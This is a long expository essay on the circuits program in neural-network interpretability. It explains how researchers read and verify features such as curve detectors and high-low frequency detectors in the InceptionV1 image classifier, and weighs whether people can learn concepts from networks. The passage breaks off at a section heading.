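# Reading concepts out of neural networks and teaching them to people: the evidence from the circuits program

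## What it means to read a concept out of a network and teach it

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Its designers choose the form of a calculation but leave millions of its numbers unset, and a training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs are right. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows, and they are hard to read from the numbers. Interpretability research tries to recover these rules. The circuits program, part of this field, began in 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI set out to explain an image classifier piece by piece. They hypothesised that the pieces would correspond to things people recognise, such as curves, fur and wheels, and that the connections between the pieces would also make sense.

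The bet that people can read the parts of a neural network matters for more than inspecting software. A network trained on more than a million photographs may develop useful visual categories that no person has put into words. If people can read its parts, they might learn those categories from it, much as a beginner learns to tell warblers apart once someone points out which markings to look at. The same hope extends to networks that play chess better than any grandmaster or find signs of disease in medical images.

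### From pixels to activations

Most of the circuits work concerns InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also called GoogLeNet. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

A photograph enters the network as three numbers for every pixel, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The first layer calculates new numbers from these, and each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it, up to the labels. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture a layer's output as a cube. Two axes are the width and height of the image, and the third is a list of detectors. The number in each cell is how strongly one detector fired at one place. The detectors are the network's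 units (Olah's group mostly writes "neurons"), and the numbers are their activations. A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 applies the same units at every position, so a unit that responds to a wheel in one corner of a photograph will also respond to a wheel in the opposite corner.

A unit takes the activations of the layer below in a small window around its position, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, and adds up the products. If the total is negative, the unit outputs zero. When the window is five by five positions, a grid of 25 weights connects each lower unit to each upper unit. A positive weight at the top left of the grid means that activity of the lower unit, up and to the left, raises the upper unit's activation, while a negative weight means that it lowers it. According to Distill, the online journal that published the circuits articles, InceptionV1 has around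 10,000 distinct units, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time.

The interesting quantities may be combinations of units rather than single units. The activations at one position of a layer form a list, h = (h₁, …, hₙ). A direction is a list of coefficients, v = (v₁, …, vₙ), and its activation is the weighted sum v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ. A single unit is the simplest direction, with one coefficient equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. A feature is a unit or direction whose activation tracks some property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them across layers.

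*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the program, describes how InceptionV1 detects dog heads. Over three layers, one set of units responds to dog heads facing left and a mirror-image set responds to dog heads facing right. Negative weights run between the two sets, so evidence for one orientation lowers the activations for the other. Units further up have positive weights from both sets and respond to a dog's head whichever way it points. A unit for a head joined to a neck draws on head detectors only on the side where the head should be. Some more direct connections bypass the left and right paths, so this account covers the main mechanism but not all of it. Training could have produced an easier solution, a unit that adds up eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and Olah and colleagues write that they were somewhat surprised that the network learned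 the more careful one.

### The three claims

*Zoom In* puts forward three claims about neural networks in general:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can rigorously study and understand these as well.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the claim of universality.

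Olah and colleagues label all three claims "speculative", but they state them strongly because they think a strong version of an idea is worth stating even at the risk of being badly wrong. Their example is the biologist Theodor Schwann, who published three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology, but the other, that cells form rather as crystals do, was badly wrong.

The evidence in "Zoom In" (2020) differs a good deal from claim to claim. For features, it rests on thousands of hours spent studying individual units, which led the researchers to believe that the typical unit, or failing that some other direction, is understandable. This is the judgment of people who know the network well, not a count over a random sample, and they concede that InceptionV1 also contains units that respond to several unrelated things, including one that responds to both cats and cars.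 The evidence for circuits is sharper, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights, and that prediction can fail. "Zoom In" describes its evidence for universality as "anecdotal", since it consists of a couple of low-level features that the researchers had noticed in several networks. They add that circuits research could survive without universality, though researchers would then have to start afresh with each important model.

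As of late 2026, the claims have been neither refuted nor established. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's core hypotheses as "not yet rigorously proven" in their long survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others. They also separate two versions of universality. The first, that different networks often arrive at similar algorithms, has decent support. The stronger version, that their internal representations converge on one shared form, has less support, and some of the similarity measures used to defend it have proved fragile. The survey is mainly about language models, so it bears on vision networks only indirectly.

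### Making a picture of what a unit responds to

The most common way to find out what a unit tracks comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that an edge at a particular angle made the cell fire. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe how the same search works on an artificial network, where researchers have the advantage that they can compute the image that excites a unit.

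Feature visualisation looks for an image x that gives the unit a high activation, a(x). It starts from an image of random noise. For every pixel, the computer works out how a slight change of colour would alter a(x), and these values together form the gradient. It then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises a(x) and repeats the process with the new image. The weights stay frozen throughout, whereas training changes them to suit the images.

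In this bare form the procedure mostly yields rubbish. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made to excite the output for "bell pepper" in another classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper with no trouble, and to a person it looks like static. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty R(x), which is large for images that look unnatural, and search for

x* = arg max [a(x) − R(x)],

that is, for the image at which activation minus penalty is greatest. Each step becomes

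xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x,

where ε₁ and ε₂ set how hard the two considerations pull. A common choice for R is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so punishes static.

The penalty also suppresses real edges, but there are other remedies. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, ran 2,560 steps for each image and, before each step, shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it slightly. This prevents the build-up of patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place. One can also restrict the search with a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This produces the most lifelike pictures, but their realism makes them the hardest to interpret, because a realistic detail may come from the second network rather than the unit. Whatever the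 settings, the picture reflects both the unit and the penalty. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn that visualisations can show compelling structure that is only weakly tied to the computation.

A unit may have several triggers, but one run produces only one image. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by making several images at once and adding to the objective a diversity term that favors differences between them. For each image, the computer builds a table G of how strongly every pair of units in a layer fires together, where Gᵢⱼ is the sum of hᵢhⱼ over all positions. It then compares the tables of every two images by their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. Subtracting this similarity from the objective penalizes images that excite the unit in the same way.

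The ordinary picture for one unit in the layer mixed4a contains two eyes under a downward curve and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the diversity term pushes the pictures to differ, some have no eyes and one curves upward, but all of them show fur. The real photographs that activate the unit support this reading, and they include one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble a dog's coat. The diversity term also shows that a unit in a higher layer, mixed5a, responds to many kinds of ball. However, the pressure to differ can add irrelevant things to the pictures, including stray eyes.

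The spoon came from the dataset examples, the real images that activate a unit most strongly. Synthetic images are still useful, mainly because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, a real image doesn't show which of its contents activated the unit. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites a unit, the cause could be the bird or the branch. Everything in a synthetic image is there because it raised the activation (or because the penalty let it through), which separates causes from things that merely accompany them. A dataset may also lack the image that would reveal what a unit responds to, and looking at only the nine strongest examples, as researchers usually do, can miss a whole class of triggers.

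Dataset examples, by contrast, show how the unit behaves on the kind of image the network is normally given. They can reveal a second trigger that optimisation missed, and they include images that activate the unit moderately, where a wrong description often fails. Olah and colleagues consider optimised images and dataset examples together "already quite a strong argument" about what a unit detects. Neither method shows how the rest of the network uses the unit, and experiments on people are needed to find out whether such pictures help anyone except the experts who make them.

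### From legible features to teaching

In a parenthetical remark in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues write that some researchers hope for more than repaired classifiers: they hope that people who come to understand a model will take from it "better abstractions for thinking about the world". They offer one candidate from their own work, a unit that responds where fine detail on one side meets smooth texture on the other. They had not expected to find it, but it made sense once they saw it, and they call it "perhaps" a small success. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) had already proposed interfaces to the representations inside models as new tools for human reasoning.

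Olah later made the idea more ambitious. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he contrasts three kinds of powerful AI. An agent acts in the world, an oracle gives advice, and a microscope AI does neither. Instead, people study its insides to understand the world better themselves. A 2019 post, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, whose author stresses that it is an interpretation of Olah's thinking, uses Google Translate as an example. The translation service is the oracle, and a microscope would give people access to all the linguistic knowledge that the service has learned but does not output. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a microscope AI is probably harder to achieve than the alternatives and less competitive, and that its appeal to him is in good part aesthetic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai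 and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, to mean training a network on a body of data and then interpreting the network to find out which patterns it learned.

Set out in order, the reasoning that leads from the claims about features to the teaching of people runs like this:

1. A network performs a task that nobody knows how to program.
2. It does so with reusable parts, the features and circuits.
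3. People can describe those parts correctly.
4. Therefore people can learn the parts, and with them some of what training discovered.

Every line can fail, and so can the passage from one to the next.

The opening premise is true of image classification, since nobody can write out the rules for recognising a spaniel, but almost everybody can already recognise one. Olah says in the interview that models have taught him "silly things, like how to classify dogs", but he could presumably recognise a dog beforehand and gained only an explicit account of that skill. So success with curves and dog heads, however complete, cannot by itself show that people will learn anything new from a network. The case for new knowledge is much stronger where networks outdo people. Sharkey and colleagues use the example of protein structure, which no human being can work out from the sequence. If a network can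 do that, something in it must reflect facts that people do not have.

The premise about reusable parts fails if a layer's computation is spread so widely that no small set of directions captures it. It can also fail less obviously, when a researcher finds a clear feature that the network doesn't use. Hu and colleagues stress the difference between information that is present in a network and information that later stages use. They draw a parallel with human vision, where scientists can decode an object's category from activity in many regions of the visual system, but only some of those regions predict how the person will categorise it.

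A feature can be hard to describe even when it is real and the network uses it. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* warns that describing a unit in words loses detail. InceptionV1 has several units for floppy ears, each tuned to a slightly different droop, length and surrounding, but "floppy ear" describes them all. Some familiar sights have no name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun strikes rippled water. Language might fail completely for abstractions that are entirely foreign to people, and the 2018 article recommends example images instead. Example images may not work, however, when a classifier relies on texture or on patterns too faint for people to notice.

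An accurate description can still be far too long for a person to learn. In 2021 Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) still lists the limits of human comprehension among the field's open problems. The 2019 post reports Olah's guess that concepts inside networks get cleaner as the networks improve, up to roughly human ability, and after that stay clean but become alien. If he is right, the concepts most worth having would be the hardest to teach, but his guess is a sketched curve with no measurements behind it.

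What is true of a model may also not be true of the world. The 2019 post quotes an older essay in which Olah compares pictures of a network's insides to the view through a telescope. One learns about the instrument, but what one learns about the stars is the remarkable part. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that interpretability interprets the model, not the world, and finds that this route has a mixed record of scientific discovery. Hu and colleagues take a middle position that seems right. A network may predict well by a different path from the one that produced its data, so a mechanism found inside it is a hypothesis about the world, to be tested with new data or experiments and, if possible, without the network. Astronomers can easily make this sort of check by pointing a second telescope at the same star. Universality would provide a similar check, because a feature that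 appears in many separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. The check would be only partial, since networks trained on the same photographs can share the same mistake.

### Three tests

Researchers in this field have never agreed on what counts as success. According to *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, people from machine learning tend to want benchmarks, while people who study human-computer interaction tend to want user studies. Olah and colleagues favour the standard of natural science, which means making a claim about a network and trying to refute it. They complain that researchers more often evaluate whether a method is useful than whether the statements it produces are true. Both questions matter for teaching, and so does a third that belongs between them.

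A true description of a feature should predict the feature's activation on images that weren't used to write the description, and it should hold up when researchers look for other triggers. If the description includes a role in a circuit, editing the weights should have the effects that role implies. If the feature is supposed to reveal something about chess or disease, the description must also be true of chess or disease, and checking that requires evidence from outside the network.

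*Can a person understand it?* A feature is legible, in the modest and measurable sense used here, if someone given a description of it in words or pictures can predict whether it will be active on a new input. The people who discovered the feature are poor subjects for this test.

Someone who has learned the feature should be able to use it to do something they could not do before, or to do something better than before, such as solving a game position or sorting a set of scans.

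The answers can differ for the same description. The first picture of the fur unit suggested the description "top of a dog's head", which anyone could understand but which was false. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers on a dial, the way ten o'clock plus five hours makes three. It used Fourier transforms, which break a quantity into waves, and researchers understood the method only afterwards. That description is true, and a person with some mathematics can follow it, but nobody will add up hours that way. A false description can even pass the test of use. People who study a few hundred scans with a wrong theory in mind may still improve from the practice alone, so checking whether the theory helped requires a comparison group that gets the same practice without it.

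## Curve detectors, the most closely studied feature in a vision model

Ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines and boundaries. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI spent months studying them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) judges them to be probably the best characterised units in the network.

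The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about what units beyond the first layer of a vision network detect. Most accepted that first-layer units detect edges, but many doubted that later units detect anything a person could name, such as an ear or a face, and suspected that they track textures or faint local patterns instead. A curve is a small step beyond an edge. A program can draw as many curves as an experiment needs, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that a patient person can trace every connection back to the image. Still, InceptionV1 was not certain to learn to detect curves, because it was trained only to label images correctly, and finding curves in ordinary photographs is a hard problem that classical computer vision has arguably never solved.

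Calling a unit a curve detector makes several claims. Curves themselves must make it fire, not something that tends to appear alongside them. It must respond to curves of any size, colour or texture, and it must have no other important trigger. The ten units together should also cover every angle. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for these claims, none of which depends on anything peculiar to curves. Four concern the units' behaviour and three the weights around them.

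### What makes the units fire

The first argument that these units detect curves comes from feature visualisation. When the team generated images to excite a curve unit as strongly as possible, they got curves every time, even when they added a term that rewarded differences between the images. The two sides of each curve have strongly contrasting colours. Olah told 80,000 Hours that a curve unit responds to any change of colour across the line, so the image that excites it most has extreme contrast. The images also contain short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, and nobody has settled why. They may appear because clock faces and spoked wheels have such lines, or they may be a by-product of how the network assembles its curve units.

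The generated images are good evidence that curves cause the unit to fire, but they show only what makes it fire most strongly. A unit could fire most strongly for curves and weakly for something else, and weak activations are far more common than strong ones. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the images to variable names in a computer program. They are suggestive and carry some causal evidence, but anyone who wants to be confident has to look further.

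The second argument uses dataset examples, which show the weaker activations too. The team concentrated on one unit, 3b:379, because the work was so laborious. The unit fires in about 11% of cases. Before negative values are set to zero, its total averages around −200, so most image patches leave it well short of firing. The team drew images at random from every level of activation, not just the highest. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the generated picture, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off angle. Images near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs. The most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

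Many of the images that activate unit 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those images might think it detects clocks. To check, the team multiplied the activations in the layer below by the weights leading to the unit, which shows how much each part of an image contributed to the unit's activation. The contributions lay along the curves in the images.

Without seeing the activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images, a fixed number from each band of activation, into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves facing more than 45 degrees the wrong way. The groups separated fairly cleanly by activation, but many images that activated the unit looked to him like neither curves nor imperfect curves.

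How much these images matter depends on how one counts. Strong activations are so rare that they vanish on a plot of frequency, where nearly everything is at or near zero. A count of that kind makes the unit look like a poor curve detector, even though its strong responses are very selective. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. The average, or expected, activation is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a),

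where p(a) is how often activation a occurs, and each level contributes a · p(a) to the sum. Take 1,000 patches, of which 890 give zero, 100 give an activation of 50 and ten give 500. The hundred weak responses add 5,000 to the total and the ten strong ones also add 5,000, so the two groups count equally although one is ten times rarer. The reasoning behind the measure is that a unit affects later layers through the size of its output. If q(a) is the fraction of images at level a that Cammarata labelled as curves or imperfect curves, their share is

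Σ a · p(a) · q(a) / Σ a · p(a).

For 3b:379 the share is 55%.

The team attributes the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. There is some evidence for this. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to get afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. When the team visualized the contributions for images he had labelled as having no curve, they found subtle curves in many of them, and they called the unit superhuman at detecting curves in these cases. But this check is somewhat circular. The weights into the unit lie along a curve, so a picture of activations multiplied by those weights will tend to look curved whatever was in the photograph. Faint curves that the experimenters had planted themselves would make a better test. The labelling does rule out a second trigger that excites the unit as strongly and as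 often as curves do, but the 45% could still include a weak one.

For the third argument, the team drew curves by computer, varying angle and radius in small steps. Natural photographs aren't labelled with these quantities, so only drawings allow a systematic test. Some very plain drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colours, the brightness or whether the shape was filled in made little difference. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially even to straight edges over a narrow band of angles, which makes sense if you think of a straight line as a curve of infinite radius.

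That tolerance raised the worry that the unit might respond to any shape pointing the right way. So the team drew angles, then shapes with gradually rounder corners. An angle excited the unit when either of its lines matched the tangent of the preferred curve, and most of all when both roughly did. Each rounder version excited it more than the one before. This is strong evidence that the unit doesn't merely detect lines or corners. But it might still respond to other shapes the team didn't draw, and drawings on a plain background are very different from photographs.

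The remaining behavioural argument is joint tuning. The team rotated photographs that strongly excited one unit. As the image turned, that unit's activation fell along a bell curve while the activation of the unit for the next angle rose, and so on around the circle. The ten units therefore respond to the same thing at different angles, but other evidence is needed to show what that thing is. The rotation test does count against a detector of whole clocks, which would keep firing as the clock turned, but not against a detector of a clock's upper-left rim, which would stop. The ten units also leave gaps between the angles they cover. Units that respond to curves at two different angles help fill these gaps, and Gorton later found combinations of units that respond at some of the missing angles.

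### How the network builds a curve unit and uses it

The fifth argument is based on the network's weights rather than on images. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in stages. First-layer units respond to short stretches of edge, later units combine these into lines and small rough curves, and the curve detectors in mixed3b draw mainly on the lines and early curve detectors in mixed3a. Each early detector also fires weakly for a curve rotated 180 degrees, a flaw the team called an echo, which the mixed3b detectors don't have.

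Olah and colleagues found that when an early curve detector and a later one prefer similar angles, the five-by-five grid of weights between them has positive values in the shape of the curve, surrounded by small negative or zero values. So at each point along the curve, a small piece of curve tangent to it raises the later detector's activation. When the two detectors prefer opposite angles, the weights along the curve are negative.

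A toy version shows what this arrangement does. Suppose the later unit detects an arch, ∩. Its weights from an early arch detector might be:

```
0  1  1  1  0
1  0  0  0  1
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0
```

Its weights from an early detector of cups, ∪, have the same pattern with −1 in place of 1. In this example, an early detector outputs 1 for a piece of curve at its own angle, 0.6 where the curve has started to turn away, 0.3 for a straight line, and 0.2, the echo, for the opposite curve. The numbers are illustrative, and a real unit has many more inputs and a constant that shifts the total.

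| In the window | From the arch detector | From the cup detector | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arch along the weighted cells | 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2 | 5 × (−0.2) = −1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| A straight line along the top row | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The bottom of a cup, resting on the middle of the top row | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × (−1) = −3.0 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Five tiny arches stacked in the middle column | 1 × 1 = 1.0 | 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

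The cup shows why the negative weights matter. Without them, the echo would have produced an output of 0.6 for a curve facing the wrong way. In the bottom row, the early detectors find about as many pieces of arch as in the top row, but four of the five fall on cells with zero weight because the pieces do not line up into a larger arch.

The same pattern recurs for all ten units, and the positive weights rotate with the preferred angle. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this kind of symmetry equivariant. Someone who understands how the network builds one curve unit more or less understands the other nine, and many of the earlier units come in rotated families too. This symmetry reduces the work of understanding the whole curve circuit about fiftyfold.

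This argument supports the claim that the units have no important second trigger. A second trigger would need its own weights, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one among the larger weights. But they report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and these could have an effect together. The weights they show are also slightly simplified. The network condenses the layer below into a shorter list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and then applies the five-by-five grid. Olah and colleagues multiply the first and last steps together, which ignores the step that sets negative numbers to zero.

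The sixth argument comes from later layers of the network. If they use the output of 3b:379 as evidence of a curve, the units that draw on it should detect curved things. Later units for circles, spirals and the surfaces of rounded objects do have weights from the curve units in the places one would expect. This addresses the worry that the feature is real but the network does not use it, which studying the unit's own responses cannot settle.

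The labels on those later units are based on much less study, however, and a quick look can mislead. Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, appears to detect upward-facing curves but also to respond at two other angles. Photographs that activate it show the rims of cups and pans viewed at a slant, so the team prefers to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They use it as an example of how subjective interpretation can become where features shift from abstract shapes to objects.

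Removing a unit gives stronger evidence that the network uses it than reading its outgoing weights does. The slides of *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) report an example involving dogs rather than curves. After the researchers removed a unit that detects a right-facing head joined to a neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

### Rebuilding the units by hand

The last and most demanding of the seven arguments is that people who understand how InceptionV1 detects curves should be able to write the weights themselves. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the procedure is to start with a network in which every weight is zero, fill in the weights by hand, and compare the result with what training produced. He said the handmade part can even replace the part it imitates in the original network.

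Olah built the first handmade curve network and Cammarata extended it. According to Olah, it reproduces hundreds of units over five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. A short program can generate the circuit's approximately 50,000 parameters because the families of units are so symmetrical. Olah calls the network a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program from an understanding of what it does, without copying its code.

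In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compare the handmade and natural units by showing drawn curves to both. The handmade units approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and angles, but are less robust to changes in colour and texture. This shortcoming matters because that robustness is part of what makes a curve detector useful on photographs. Much of the complexity of the early layers may go into achieving it.

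The reconstruction proves that the algorithm people read from the weights is enough to detect clean curves. This rules out the possibility that the account of tangents and opposing angles only sounds plausible while the weights do something else. The trained network also does more than this algorithm, as the difference in colour and texture shows. The natural unit behaves best on drawn curves. The 45% of its activity that Cammarata's labels did not account for arises on photographs, so matching the unit on drawings does little to explain it.

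### The weak points in the case

The drawings also showed that the curve units are fragile, which the team concedes. On a plot of activation against angle and radius, the region where 3b:379 fires breaks up into thin wisps, and a barely visible change in the drawing can shift the activation by several standard deviations. The team adds that the problem is general and appears as early as the network's second layer. They expect that changing an image's pixels would turn up worse cases, because it allows far more freedom than changing angle and radius. Because of this fragility, someone who knows that the unit detects curves at a certain angle can predict roughly when it will fire, but not its exact response to a particular curve.

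A narrower weakness is that Cammarata did the labelling alone. He had a stake in the result, and by his own account his eyes tired. He hid the activations from himself, which protects against conscious bias, but he knew what shape the unit was supposed to detect and used that shape to define the groups. Because nobody else labelled the images, we don't know how often two people would agree on what counts as an imperfect curve. For the same reason, the team has no independent estimate of how many labelling errors there were, though it uses such errors to explain away awkward images. The 55% figure relies on these labels, so it is best read as rough. The other six arguments don't use them, and the drawn curves in particular need no judgment about what is in the image.

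The team expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. At a rate of ten units every three months, studying the roughly 10,000 units of InceptionV1 would take 250 years, and InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. The team replies that they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance, and spent the months confirming that impression, exploring details and inventing techniques that others can reuse. Olah's slides from 2020 support this, reporting that the group by then understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. But nobody had studied most of those units as closely as the curve family, so the figure depends on how reliable first impressions are. The curve study confirmed the team's first impression of one feature, which they had picked partly because it was easy to test.

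Olah gave 80,000 Hours several reasons for optimism about understanding larger networks. Big models may turn out to be easier to understand in some respects, and recurring patterns such as the rotated families can shrink the problem by orders of magnitude. If the stakes were high enough, society might pay for many people to do the analysis. Researchers might also find larger structures, comparable to the tissues of a body, that they could study without tracing every unit. He offered these as hopes, and the curve work gives evidence only that symmetry can shrink the problem.

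A newer objection is that the ten units, even if accurately described, may not be the right things to describe. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, re-examined InceptionV1 with a method that looks for groups of directions instead of single ones. One group of 16 directions stayed active for curves at every angle. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, the group's activations traced a closed loop. On this view, the network represents a curve's angle as a position on one continuous loop, and each of the ten units responds to positions along part of it.

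Fel and colleagues split the loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve turns through 360 degrees. The first three account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation, or 89% together. The first distinguishes every angle. The second has the same value for a curve and for its opposite, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain why some curve units respond at two angles 180 degrees apart. A sum of such waves can produce the narrow response of a single unit. For example, if θ is the distance from the preferred angle, then

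cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ

equals 3 at the preferred angle and 0 at 45 degrees from it, and stays close to zero or below it everywhere further away. Set the negative values to zero, as the network does, and what remains is a bump around one angle.

The older description is still accurate, since each unit does fire for curves at a certain angle. But the result counts against the stronger claim in *Zoom In* that features, in the sense of single directions, are the fundamental parts of the network. A person who learned the ten units one by one would understand each correctly but miss the simpler structure behind them.

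The team also built a prototype that uses the curve units' activations to trace the curves in a photograph, and another that finds butterflies and fits smooth outlines to them. They did not compare the prototypes in detail with established methods, and thought classical algorithms tuned for curve tracing would probably do better. For anyone hoping to learn something new from the network, the most interesting lead is the set of faint curves that Cammarata missed and the unit apparently detected. If those curves are real, people might learn to notice them.

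### Curve-selective cells in the brain

Neuroscientists found cells that respond to curved boundaries long before anyone looked for curve detectors in InceptionV1, and the experiments with drawn curves copy those earlier neuroscience experiments. Many of these cells are in V4, an area midway along the primate brain's pathway for processing shape. A typical cell responds to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's boundary, such as a sharp point at the upper left.

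Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, tested whether an artificial network develops the same preference. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier also trained on ImageNet, and showed it 362 simple shapes that an earlier study had shown to macaque monkeys: 51 outlines, each in up to eight rotations. To each unit they fitted a model with two bell curves,

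response ∝ exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(φ − μ_φ)² / 2σ_φ²),

where c is the curvature of a piece of boundary and φ is its angular position around the centre of the shape. The μ values are what the unit prefers and the σ values how tolerant it is. One unit in the second layer preferred sharp points at the upper left, and its responses correlated at 0.78 with the model's predictions. For a well-fitted V4 cell that preferred sharp points on the left, the figure was 0.76.

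The whole population matched about as well. In every layer after the first, the median fit was somewhat better than for the 109 V4 cells, but the V4 cells fit better once Pospisil and colleagues corrected for noise in the recordings. They also fitted the model to a copy of AlexNet with random weights. Only about 14% of its units had correlations above 0.5, and none reached the upper range found in the trained network or in V4. The effect therefore comes from training on photographs, not from the architecture alone.

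A V4 cell also keeps its preferences among shapes when they move within its field of view. The second-layer unit that fitted the model so well changed its ranking of the shapes quickly as they moved away from the centre, while units in deeper layers kept their rankings over larger shifts. The match with V4 is therefore best some way deeper in the network than the layer where good fits first appear.

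These results concern a different network and a somewhat different property from the angle of a curve, so they don't confirm that the monkey brain has a counterpart to 3b:379. Fel and colleagues place the curve loop of InceptionV1 nearer to V1 and V2, the areas that come before V4, and predict that a code for curvature and position like V4's should appear in deeper layers. Some evidence for a closer likeness comes from another group, which used a procedure similar to feature visualisation on a cell in a macaque's V4. One of the images that excited the cell most was a circle with lines sticking out of it, much like the comb's teeth in the pictures from InceptionV1. This is a single cell, and the OpenAI team themselves call the evidence weak.

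## High-low frequency detectors, an unexpected feature with a counterpart in the mouse brain

Someone guessing what a vision network contains would probably think of curves early on, so the curve study couldn't show whether people can read a feature they hadn't already thought of. A family of fifteen units in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, is a better test. Each unit fires when fine texture fills one side of its window and smooth or blurred texture fills the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they found the family unexpectedly while systematically going through the early layers. The units at first confused Olah and colleagues, who later described them as a possible small success in learning from a network.

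### Fine and coarse detail

Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. If the brightness of a row of stripes follows

b(x) = 1 + sin(2πfx),

then f is the number of light-dark pairs per unit of distance x. A high f gives hairlines and a low f gives broad bands. One can write any patch of an image as a sum of such waves at different frequencies and angles. In a patch of fur, gravel or newsprint the high frequencies are strong, whereas clear sky and anything out of focus contain mostly low ones.

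A change in frequency can reveal a border even when average brightness is the same on both sides. Suppose the pixels on one side run 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and those on the other are all 1. Both sides have an average brightness of 1, so a unit that compares averages cannot detect the border, although a person would immediately see where the stripes stop.

Photographs contain many borders like this because a lens focuses at one distance. Light from a point further away spreads over a small disc, which makes each pixel an average of its neighbours. Averaging adjacent pairs turns 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 into 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the stripes vanish. The same averaging turns 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 into 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, which is still a step from dark to light. Blur removes high frequencies and mostly preserves low ones, so when a sharp bird sits in front of blurred leaves, the frequency changes at the bird's outline.

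### Reading the fifteen units

Schubert and colleagues began with the methods that had worked for curves. The feature visualisations all had a finely patterned side and a smooth side. This contrast in frequency remained when the team added a diversity term, although other details changed.

The dataset examples for unit 136, one of the detectors, include the metal lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, mostly against blurred backgrounds. But the unit also fires for the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. In some of these images the frequency changes without a boundary between objects, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish high-low frequency detectors from boundary detectors.

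Schubert and colleagues report no test of the high-low frequency detectors comparable to Cammarata's blind sorting of images for the curve unit, so it is less certain how these detectors behave when they fire weakly.

For the tuning curves, the team drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the dividing line step by step and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, since they didn't know how large the difference had to be. Each unit responded only to a limited range of angles, but together the units covered the full circle, as the curve detectors do.

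### Two groups of inputs, arranged in space

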